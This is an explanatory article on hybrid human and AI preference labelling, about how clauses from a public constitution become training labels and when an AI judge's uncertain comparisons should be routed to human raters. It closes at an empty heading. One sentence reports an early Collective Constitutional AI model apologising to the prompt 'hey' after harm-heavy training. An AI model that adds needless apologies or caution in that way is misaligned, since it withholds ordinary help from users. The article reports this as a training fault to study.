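# Routing hard comparisons to human raters in hybrid human and AI feedback

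## How public principles become training labels, and where human raters come in

In hybrid human and AI feedback, people and an AI system share the work of judging a language model's answers. Developers use these judgements to turn a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. In some projects the standards come from members of the public, who write and vote on a list of principles. A language model usually applies those principles to actual answers, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times, because people are slow and cost money. Routing means sending a small share of these decisions to human raters, ideally those the judging model would get wrong.

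### From a comparison to a trained model

The basic unit of feedback is a comparison, which consists of one prompt and two candidate answers. A preference label marks which answer is better, either outright or as a probability, such as a 0.7 probability that answer A is better. Developers use many labelled comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the gap between two scores determines the probability that the first answer is better than the second. During reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

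Nobody reads most of the answers at that last stage, so a consistent fault in the labels can end up in the assistant's behaviour. In Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI*, for example, the team had included too many comparisons about harm in the training mix, and an early model responded to the prompt "hey" by apologising for its previous responses.

When paid raters supply the labels, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. When a language model supplies them, it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the labelling model is the judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave the judge a set of written principles, which they called a constitution. For each comparison they drew one of 16 principles at random and put it into a multiple-choice question together with the conversation and the two answers. They then read off the probabilities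 that the judge assigned to "A" and to "B", and these became the label. (In an earlier stage the model had criticised and rewritten its own answers under similar principles.)

Probabilities worked much better as labels than plain verdicts. Bai and colleagues attribute this to calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and how often it is right. The advantage vanished when they had the judge reason step by step first, because it usually settled on one option while reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. As a crude fix, they forced every such probability into the range from 40 to 60 percent.

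On 221 older test comparisons, models acting as judges already picked the better answer well over 90 percent of the time, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. On the combined set, the largest models, reasoning step by step, did nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the test covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the researchers understood them, so it doesn't directly show how well models apply principles that other people wrote. The judging model's capabilities also limit the quality of its feedback, which *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) still lists among the method's open problems.

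The 2022 method was already a hybrid. Its reward model learned from 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons about harmlessness. Bai and colleagues say in a footnote that they could have mixed human and AI labels within each topic, but kept them separate to show what AI labels could do alone. The method therefore assigned comparisons by topic, regardless of difficulty, whereas routing assigns each comparison individually, regardless of topic. Mixed labelling has since become common practice. For the reward-model data in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, language-model judges used nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

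### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The standard example of a publicly written constitution is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that holds public-input exercises on AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region, but it could not track race. The team admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements.

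The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and may add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two probabilities to get what they call group-aware consensus. The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with about 85 percent agreement in both groups just reaches it, but one with unanimous support in one group and 70 percent in the other does not. The cut-off fell there only because the team wanted 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that training would be likely to work.

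The researchers then merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions to a judge ("Choose the response that..."), which left 75 clauses. Training followed the 2022 recipe exactly. A judge decided which of two answers fitted a clause better, and the human labels for helpfulness stayed as they were, so the public's clauses governed only the AI-labelled part of the data. The team also reused the old prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake", since some public clauses may not apply to such prompts. If all 75 clauses come up equally often, a set as large as the one from 2022 would give each clause about 2,400 comparisons, and for a clause about accessibility or creativity, many of those would be irrelevant.

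The resulting model showed less social bias than a model trained the same way on Anthropic's principles, on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did as well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's clauses, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, still described the question as uninvestigated. The project also did not report how often the judge applied a clause as the public would have, which is the first number needed to estimate what human raters could add.

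The participants themselves voted on sentences and never on pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to carry it out, and that examples of model behaviour would have helped. Human raters can come in at exactly this point, after the public has settled the wording and while the judge is applying it. (Who those raters should be is a separate problem.)

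In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document in which it explains its reasons to the model, according to Vice's *Claude’s Creator Wrote a Constitution for Claude* (2026). The new text runs to 84 pages, and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of its outside reviewers, notes in Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) that Anthropic does not present it as a constitution "flowing from the governed". OpenAI has asked the public about answers as well as rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI explains that in a separate, later exercise, which started from the prompts of that study, participants ranked whole answers and then rated criteria for an answer on a scale from −10 to 10. The 75 clauses of 2023 are still more convenient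 for studying routing, because each is a single instruction that a judge can apply to a single comparison, and both the clauses and the votes behind them are public.

### One clause, one comparison

Clause 23 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) is a good example of a nuanced clause. Under it, the judge should prefer the answer that offers more "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The researchers merged three public statements to write it. One participant asked for objective information on all sides of a question or political disagreement, another for all sides of a situation, and a third for balance between "both sides of the political spectrum". The merged wording, which nobody voted on, is broader than the third statement because it covers every subject on which someone holds a dissenting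 view.

Now take an invented comparison. A user writes: "My city is voting on rent control next month. Is it a good idea?"

- Answer A gives one paragraph to supporters (tenants can stay in their homes, and sudden increases stop) and one of equal length to opponents (builders put up fewer flats, and landlords neglect the ones they have). It ends by saying that the choice depends on what voters value.
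- Answer B opens with the research. Sitting tenants gain, the supply of rented homes tends to shrink, and most economists therefore advise against the policy. The supporters' case gets one sentence.

Suppose B's summary of the research is accurate. Two people could still read clause 23 correctly and disagree about which answer fits it better. A reader who gives most weight to "all sides" will pick A, while one who gives most weight to "objective" may well pick B, reasoning that equal space for unequal evidence misinforms people. The neighbouring clauses do not settle the disagreement, because clauses 26 (the answer most grounded in facts) and 62 (facts rather than opinion) favour B, whereas clause 42 (the answer that best acknowledges more than one correct answer) favours A. The method draws one clause at random for each comparison, so the same pair could get opposite labels on two draws.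 Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model.

Their published examples show both readings. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution said no and explained the evidence, without presenting the doubters' case. On survey questions about politics, it declined to give an opinion more often than the comparison model did. The researchers attribute both habits to the constitution's emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of each clause separately. Rent control falls between these two cases because there is research to report, but how to vote on it also depends on values.

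### What routing can add, in points

A routing scheme determines whether each comparison keeps the judge's label or goes to a person. The human budget is the number or share of comparisons for which the project can pay for human labels. Coverage is the share for which the scheme accepts the judge's label, so if people label all the rest, a scheme with 90 percent coverage sends them 10 percent. The term "coverage" comes from research on judges that may abstain. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), for example, reports both coverage and agreement with human labels on chat preferences and summaries. In this research, doubtful cases often go to another automatic step and never reach a person. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) passes them to a second mode of evaluation, and in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking* they can move up a chain of larger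 judges.

The basic accounting is short. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy over all comparisons and *r* the share that goes to people. On those routed cases, let *j* be the judge's accuracy and *h* the raters' accuracy. Labels outside the routed share stay as they were, so only the routed part changes:

accuracy after routing = *A* + *r* × (*h* − *j*)

Suppose the judge labels 1,000 comparisons and gets 800 right. The budget pays for 100 human labels, and a good routing signal selects 100 hard comparisons, of which the judge got only 50 right. The human raters get 80 of those 100 right. They correct 40 of the judge's 50 mistakes but replace 10 of its correct labels with wrong ones, for a net gain of 30 correct labels. Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 83 percent (0.80 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.83).

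*h* is the raters' accuracy on the routed cases, which may be much lower than their accuracy in general. If they were right on only 45 of those 100 hard cases, routing would lower overall accuracy to 79.5 percent. The choice of which comparisons to route matters just as much. If the project had sent 100 comparisons at random, the judge would already have had about 80 of them right, and raters who got 90 right would have raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

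Correction alone can never add more percentage points than the share of cases routed, because the difference *h* − *j* cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the judge is wrong on every routed case and the raters are right on every one. With a 5 percent budget, a judge at 70 percent accuracy cannot get past 75 percent, however good the raters are. In practice the limit is often lower. If the signal finds cases where the judge is guessing between two answers, the judge is already right on half of them, so even perfect raters add only half the routed share. A larger gain requires finding cases on which the judge is wrong more than half the time.

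For a set the size of the 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons of 2022, a 5 percent budget pays for about 9,100 human labels and yields a gain of at most five percentage points. If each routed case needs three raters, the same budget covers a third as many cases, and the maximum gain falls below two points.

All of these figures depend on a reference label, the label counted as correct. The rent-control comparison has none. The nearest substitute is probably the majority view among the public that the clause came from. If that public is split almost evenly, *h* and *j* measure little more than which side a label agrees with.

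The ceiling applies only when human labels simply replace the judge's labels on the same cases. A project can also use human labels to retrain the judge or rewrite an ambiguous clause. Either step changes labels on comparisons that no person has seen, so the gain or damage can exceed the share of comparisons routed to people.

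## What makes a comparison hard

Routing a comparison to a human rater helps when the AI judge is wrong about it and the rater would be right. Comparisons can also be hard for other reasons, and the judge's probability does not show which reason applies. A judge that puts 50 percent on each answer may lack a relevant fact, or it may be correctly predicting that the public would split evenly. A human label is far more useful in the first case.

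### Five sources of difficulty

The rent-control question can illustrate five sources of difficulty, with a new pair of answers or a new clause each time.

Suppose both answers present the two sides fairly, but A reports that the measure on the ballot exempts new buildings, while B reports that it covers every flat in the city. Clause 26 asks for the answer most grounded in facts. The city drafted the measure after the judge's training data ended, so the judge can only guess. A rater who looks up the text will pick the right answer, and so will nearly everyone else who does. Here the judge lacks knowledge, and a human label corrects it. (A rater who doesn't look anything up is guessing too.)

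Distinguishing this kind of difficulty from difficulty that everyone shares requires at least two human labels per case. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses that the judge had also labelled, and a second expert labelled 100 of those. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, the judge agreed with the expert about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (a κ of 0.52 against 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to the paper, this suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the question itself. But where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time. The experts could evidently settle those cases, so much of the difficulty there came from the judge.

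The original rent-control comparison is missing no facts, yet careful readers of clause 23 still disagree. If 60 percent of the public favour A, a single rater drawn at random will pick B 40 percent of the time, and a majority of three raters will pick B about 35 percent of the time. The label therefore depends on which raters are drawn, and it can't correct a mistake because neither answer is one.

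Annotators often disagree in ordinary preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of chat comparisons that several people had labelled. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39 percent of pairs in one set and 24 percent in the other, even after the team excluded pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Most disagreements came from matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and few came from annotators' errors. These annotators judged answers in general, without a clause to apply, and a clause could reduce such disagreements or create new ones.

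If the answers stay the same but clause 23 is replaced with clause 71 in Anthropic's public constitution, which asks for the "most worthwhile" response, raters must decide whether that means the answer that helps the user decide how to vote or the one that teaches the user most about housing. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, cite this clause and its neighbour "most acceptable" as too vague to offer clear guidance. Two raters with the same values may pick different answers here because they interpret the wording differently. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish ambiguous tasks, whose instructions contain too little information, from subjective tasks, where the label depends on the rater's own values or beliefs. They cite evidence that managers often treat all low agreement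 as rater error and refuse to pay the raters, which does not fix unclear instructions.

A rater's label under a vague clause can set a precedent, but only if later decisions follow it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing a constitution with human decisions on cases from varied contexts and cultures, to illustrate what the principles mean. Courts in the United States follow earlier rulings, but He and colleagues point out that training on a constitution has no comparable mechanism. Unless someone records how the rater read the clause and applies that reading to similar comparisons, the label is only one of perhaps 180,000.

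Clauses can also conflict even when each is clear. Suppose response A sets out the case for and against rent control in six paragraphs, and response B gives each side one sentence. Clause 23 favours A, while clause 17, which calls for clear and concise answers, favours B. The judge may be confident under both clauses, so its uncertainty won't reveal the conflict. This is a problem because a single assistant has to learn from both labels. A rater can set a priority between the clauses only by seeing both, not just the one drawn for that comparison. Picking A then puts balance above brevity, at least for questions like this one. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes every preference label, whether from a person or a model, as an act of interpretation that includes settling such conflicts.

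Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles conflict. They took 21 seed principles from the Collective Constitutional AI exercise and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. In 15 to 20 percent of the pairs in two safety datasets, at least two principles favoured opposite answers. Under this definition, adding a principle to a list can only add conflicts, so a list of 75 would probably produce more. The human labels in one of the datasets implied a rough order of priority, with the rejection of conspiracy theories near the top and free speech near the bottom, though no principle always won. These results all depend on how GPT-4o read each principle, and Buyl and colleagues concede that even a single principle can leave room for discretion.

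For the last variant, let B be a copy of A that puts the landlords' case first. Clause 23 gives no reason to prefer either answer. If a rater has to choose one anyway, the label adds little information. Reward models are poor at spotting such ties. Zhang and colleagues report that one leading reward model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84 percent when people agreed on a winner, and 76 percent when most people called a tie.

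Raters can split 50/50 because the two responses are nearly equal or because people disagree about which is better. Asking the same raters again some weeks later can help distinguish these cases, since people with a real view will mostly repeat it and people who picked at random often won't. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reported such a check.

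### Ignorance and disagreement in one number

More labels shrink some of these difficulties and only measure others. Information theory offers a way to separate the two effects. Let the pool be the group of people whose labels the project wants, and let *p* be the share of the pool that would choose answer A. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the project holds a belief about it, and the average of that belief, *m*, is the predicted probability that the next label will be A. Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. For two answers it runs from 0 bits, when everyone chooses the same one, to 1 bit, when the odds are even. The entropy of the predicted label then divides exactly:

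entropy of the predicted label = expected entropy of the pool's labels + information that one more label gives about the pool

In symbols, H(*m*) = E[H(*p*)] + I(*y*; *p*), where *y* is the next label. The first term, the expected entropy of the pool's labels, measures genuine disagreement, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures the judge's ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce only the second. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed using the second term to choose which questions to ask. This favours questions where the hypotheses that still seem plausible differ most in the answers they predict.

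Take two comparisons with a predicted label of exactly 50/50, and therefore a total entropy of 1 bit each. For one of them, 100 raters have already answered, and 50 chose each side. For the other there are no labels, and every value of *p* from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. If the project started from that same open-minded belief in both cases, the sums are:

| | Genuine disagreement | Judge ignorance | Estimated share for A after one more label for A |
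|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, evenly split | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits | 50.5% |
| No labels | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 67% |

A scheme that ranks comparisons by total entropy gives these two the same priority, although another label would barely change the estimate for one and would change it a lot for the other. It can also rank comparisons in the wrong order. Suppose that for a third comparison the judge predicts 90 percent for A, nobody has labelled it, and the project gives the prediction the weight of two human labels. Its total entropy is only 0.47 bits, so it ranks below the evenly split comparison. But 0.19 of those bits come from ignorance, more than 25 times as much as in the comparison with 100 labels.

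The formula doesn't distinguish all five sources of difficulty. Missing knowledge counts as ignorance if the raters can supply it. A split public, a vague clause and a near-tie all count as disagreement, because more labels under the same instructions would not remove them. A conflict between clauses also counts as disagreement if raters see both clauses, but the formula misses it if they see only one. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates disagreement caused by an imprecise task, by missing context and by the annotators themselves, whereas the formula adds all three together. Disagreement that the formula treats as irreducible may therefore disappear when someone rewrites a vague clause.

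### A test on dice and on sentence pairs

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) turns the formula into a routing method. The judge first predicts how the pool would divide, for example 70 percent for A. A parameter called trust sets how many human labels the prediction counts as. With a trust of 5, it counts as 3.5 labels for A and 1.5 for B. If five raters then choose A once and B four times, the totals become 4.5 and 5.5, and the estimate for A falls to 45 percent. These totals are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which represents the belief about the pool. The method computes both parts of the entropy from them without calling the judge again.

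The method estimates how much to trust the judge on each item, using a small regression on features such as the judge's stated confidence, how far its prediction shifts when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to those people have already labelled. It chooses the feature weights that maximize the likelihood of the labels collected so far. The trust estimate changes how much the judge's prediction counts, but not the prediction itself.

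Lail first tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, whose true probabilities are known exactly. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, predicted from a description of each die how 100 rolls would divide among the faces. Rolls stand in for human labels, so a fair die is like a public split evenly three ways. The descriptions ranged from no information to nearly complete, and the method also used up to ten actual rolls per die. The method's estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. Its estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the true error.

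The two parts can therefore be separated under favorable conditions, in which the regression receives the information level of each description as a feature. Real comparisons don't come with that label. Total entropy also tracked error fairly well on the dice (0.57), because this judge predicted equal odds whenever it had no useful information.

The judge's stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, was useless as a signal. It averaged 91 when the description contained no information, 0.4 when the description gave only a weak hint, and 15 when the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

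The second experiment used real human disagreement from ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, with 100 labels for each of several thousand items. In the part that Lail used, workers read two sentences and decide whether the second is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie and colleagues chose 3,113 pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. They screened the workers with items that had near-unanimous answers, which makes carelessness a less likely cause of the splits. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the second says that the person is "falling to safety". Fifty workers labeled the second sentence definitely correct and fifty chose "neither".

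With 100 labels per pair, the majority answer changed for 25 percent of the pairs from one source and 32 percent from the other. Three votes out of five had been a poor guide to what most people think. A project that buys three or five labels per routed case would face the same problem on its closest splits. The models of 2020 matched the majority about 90 percent of the time on the pairs where people agreed most, and about half the time where they agreed least. Anyone looking for such a model's "errors" by checking its answers against the majority label would mostly have found pairs that divided people.

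*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) attributes some disagreement in this type of task to sentences with several legitimate readings, and some to instructions that could be worded more clearly.

Lail had the judge predict how the 100 workers split, revealed between 0 and 10 of their labels per pair, and used different rules to choose the 10 percent of pairs (311) to label further. The score is the total error removed. Each pair's error is the sum of the gaps between estimated and actual shares, and ranges from 0 to 2.

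| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking pairs by ignorance removed 83 percent more error than ranking them by entropy, which did no better than chance. Both gains were small, at about 0.05 per chosen pair for ignorance and 0.03 for entropy. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the full method. The regression had found the judge almost equally trustworthy on every pair, with each prediction worth about five labels, so the estimates of ignorance mostly followed the label counts. Lail had planned to make the comparison between entropy and the expected value of one more label the main result, but it was inconclusive.

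This matters for routing because a project usually starts with no human labels on the comparisons it might route. Label counts are then equal, and if trust is also nearly equal, ranking by ignorance and ranking by entropy give almost the same order. The ChaosNLI result therefore supports a modest rule for later rounds, which is not to pay for more labels on comparisons that people have already labelled many times. It does not show that the method can find the unlabelled comparisons on which the judge is ignorant. Lail says the decisive test needs data on which the judge's familiarity varies, with many labels per item, and knows of no public dataset that offers both. The paper is also a single-author preprint from a company, Composo AI. It tests one judge model and contains no preference comparisons, let alone comparisons under a public principle.

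### When a split is worth sending to people

Lail advises projects to send people the items the judge knows too little about, and to leave out those on which people genuinely disagree. This advice follows mathematically if the aim is to estimate how the pool divides. Once a project has measured a split, it can also use that split for training. An even split becomes a label of 0.5, which pushes the reward model to score the two answers equally.

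The advice still allows for sending divisive comparisons to human raters. The project can't be sure that a comparison is divisive before anyone has labelled it, and language-model judges are little help, because Zhang and colleagues found that they consistently picked a winner even where people disagreed. If a judge predicts 90 percent for A and the public divides evenly, the judge's error counts as ignorance in Lail's sense, and a handful of labels would probably expose it. By Lail's reasoning, the first few labels for a divisive comparison are therefore worth collecting.

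Deciding what to do about a known disagreement between raters is harder than detecting it. Many disagreements in chat data, such as those over bullet points, are too minor to justify consulting the public. In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, length played a part in 38 and 44 percent of disagreements, and formatting in 20 and 32 percent.

The rent-control split is different because it concerns what "balanced" means. Huang and colleagues set out to align a model with public input, but the Polis votes did not settle this point. A label of 0.5 would record the division accurately but leave the assistant's behaviour to depend on other labels or earlier training. Lail's advice is right that a 101st vote between A and B would achieve nothing, but it is wrong if it keeps such cases away from people altogether, because the public should have a say in what "balanced" means. It would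 be a better use of people's time to ask them the more general question of whether a balanced answer should still give both sides equal space when most experts agree about a policy's effects. The answer would serve as a precedent for every comparison of this type.

An even split can also come from two very different situations. If the two opinion groups from the Polis exercise are the same size, a 50/50 result may mean that each group is evenly divided, or that 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other prefer A. Lail's model describes the pool as a whole, so it treats these situations as identical. Group-aware consensus distinguishes them, giving answer A a score of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) in the evenly divided case and 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) in the polarised one. In a polarised case, a single rater's label depends mainly on the rater's group, and the project can only notice this if it records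 the group along with the label.

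## Routing on one judge's uncertainty

In the simplest routing scheme, one AI judge labels every comparison, and the project sends the ones it is least confident about to people. This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong, which depends on how the project measures confidence. Researchers have compared half a dozen measures, nearly all on chat answers and summaries that people judged overall rather than against a specific clause.

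### Ways to measure a judge's confidence

Suppose the judge reads the rent-control comparison and picks answer A. The most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label, say 0.9. A project can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or run it five times with some randomness and count how many runs pick A.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a confidence measure called simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge five comparisons labeled by one real annotator, and the judge predicts what that person would choose next. It does this for five annotators. The average of the five predictions gives both the label and the confidence, so the confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree.

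Another measure deals with position bias, the tendency of language-model judges to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) runs the judge on both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first but 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The entropy of that average is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit, whereas the first order alone would give 0.47 bits. An older, cruder version only checks whether the judge picks the same answer both times.

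Researchers score such measures in two ways. For calibration error, they sort the labels into ten bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A scheme that routes the least confident labels to human raters depends entirely on the ranking.

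Badshah and colleagues tested all six measures on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with human labels. These are the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Measure | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.212 | 0.464 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.182 | 0.600 |
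| Same choice in both orders | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Entropy averaged over both orders | 0.174 | 0.777 |

Stated confidence has the best calibration and the worst ranking. A judge that states about 80 percent confidence in every label and is right about 75 percent of the time has a small calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which labels are wrong. Across four judges and three datasets, the ranking score of stated confidence was always between 0.45 and 0.50. Lail's judge on the dice was no better at stating its confidence. A project that checks only calibration could therefore choose a measure that routes comparisons more or less at random.

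In five of the six cases Badshah and colleagues tried, ranking labels by agreement across five samples was no better than chance at separating correct labels from wrong ones. Agreement can take only three values, because the majority is always three, four or five votes out of five. Taking the majority vote did raise the share of correct labels for this judge, from 77 to 84 percent.

The simulated annotators method scored low partly because *SCOPE* counted the annotators' votes, while Jung and colleagues averaged the underlying probabilities, which vary more finely. In the original tests, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the averaged version had a ranking score of 0.723 on chat answers, compared with 0.642 for the plain probability.

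That gain may have little to do with imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels in the prompts with coin flips, the score on chat answers was still 0.705, so most of the improvement there must have come from averaging over five prompts. On summaries, coin flips barely improved ranking (0.731 to 0.734), while real labels improved it modestly (to 0.755). Simulating the public that wrote a constitution would in any case require some comparisons labelled by its members, and the participants in the Polis exercise voted only on sentences.

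Averaging over both orders is the best of these measures on current evidence. It takes two runs of the judge and no human examples, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. It also works best on judges that answer without reasoning first. *SCOPE* removed the request for an explanation from its prompts in order to read the probabilities directly. Reasoning first tends to make a judge's probabilities overconfident, as it did in Constitutional AI. A project may therefore have to choose between a judge that reasons well and one whose uncertainty it can measure.

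### Training a predictor of the judge's mistakes

A project that already has human labels can also use them to predict when the judge is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and states its confidence. A simple regression combines the probabilities behind the answer, the stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" flags to estimate whether the answer is correct.

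Such a predictor can learn from training that a certain kind of answer is usually wrong, and so find cases where the judge does worse than a coin flip. No measure of the judge's own probability can identify these cases, because in a choice between two answers, the judge's probability for the one it picked cannot fall below 50 percent.

On short English texts, GPT-4o-mini got 150 of about 900 test cases wrong. The predictor sent 148 cases to review, and the published scores imply that roughly 105 of them were real mistakes. Routing on the plain probability sent 339 cases to review and caught about 119 mistakes. Some mistakes may have been easy to spot, because an "inconclusive" verdict never matches a yes-or-no reference label.

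The financial saving is much smaller than Bachar and colleagues suggest. They assume that a review costs 64 percent as much as an undetected mistake, and report that costs fell from $127 to $38. But their formula deducts each caught mistake twice, once because the mistake no longer gets through and again as a credit against the review. If each caught mistake is deducted only once, the 148 reviews cost as much as 95 mistakes and prevent about 105, which saves around 7 percent of the original cost. By the same count, routing on the plain probability would have cost more than trusting the model on every comparison.

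The results on videos were also weaker. On the texts, the predictor ranked mistakes better than the single measures for all seven models tested, but on videos in twelve languages it did so for only three of nine. The video predictors learned from about 800 examples and the text predictors from about 3,500, which may explain part of the difference, though the videos were also harder. A project with a 5 percent budget on the 2022 data would need 3,500 labels, more than a third of the human labels it could buy, before it could route any comparisons.

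The flags could still be useful for public principles. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with an inconclusive definition to revise the policy. Under a public constitution, an inconclusive-definition flag on a vague clause like number 71 would be a reason to rewrite the clause. The experiments show that the flags help predict mistakes, but they don't test whether the model picks the right flag, and the models used either one in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

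### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Once a project has a confidence measure, it must decide how much confidence is enough. Accepting every label with a confidence above 0.9 does not ensure that 90 percent of them are right, because judges are often overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* replaces this guess with a procedure:

1. People label a calibration set, 500 comparisons in most of the experiments, drawn from the same source as the comparisons that the judge will label later.
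2. The judge labels the same comparisons, and the project starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
3. Among the *n* calibration labels above the threshold, the project counts the *k* labels that differ from the human ones, and computes an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is within the allowed risk, the project lowers the threshold and repeats step 3. Once the bound exceeds the allowed risk, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

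The bound in step 3 allows for luck. Five errors in 100 labels suggest an error rate of 5 percent, but a judge with a somewhat higher rate could have had a good run. The exact binomial bound is the highest error rate *R* at which *k* or fewer errors would still be reasonably likely:

upper bound = the largest *R* for which P(Binomial(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the bound. At δ = 0.1, or 90 percent confidence, 5 errors in 100 labels give an upper bound of about 9 percent. One error in 20 labels is the same observed rate, but the bound rises to about 18 percent because a smaller sample is weaker evidence against a high error rate.

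The project can test many thresholds without a further correction for multiple testing because it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. The procedure guarantees, with 90 percent confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the accepted labels will agree with people at least as often as the project required.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90 percent agreement. They randomly divided the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times, and the accepted labels met the target in 90.8 percent of the divisions, as the theory predicts. The procedure accepted 55.7 percent of the labels on average. Accepting every label to which GPT-4-turbo gave a confidence of at least 0.9 covered 89.6 percent of the labels, but met the target in only 42 percent of the divisions.

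On chat answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 77.8 percent of the time when it labelled everything. When the target was 80 percent agreement, a sequence of judges ending with GPT-4-turbo labelled 77.6 percent of the comparisons, and a weaker sequence without it labelled 68.3 percent. A project can reach the same target with weaker judges, but they leave more comparisons for someone else to label.

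The procedure only decides which labels to keep, and nobody labelled the remaining comparisons, so the experiments don't measure the combined accuracy of judge and human raters. The team did ask three to five people to label each of 600 chat comparisons, and found that people agreed less where the judges had abstained. On average, 81.5 percent of people chose the majority answer when the judges had abstained, compared with 90.2 percent when a judge had given a label.

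Low confidence thus partly tracks human disagreement, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that the judges abstain for good reasons. This is a mixed result for routing, since a comparison that divides people may not have a correct label. Still, 81.5 percent agreement is far from an even split, so most of the abstained cases seem to have had an answer that most people could agree on.

### The current form of the method

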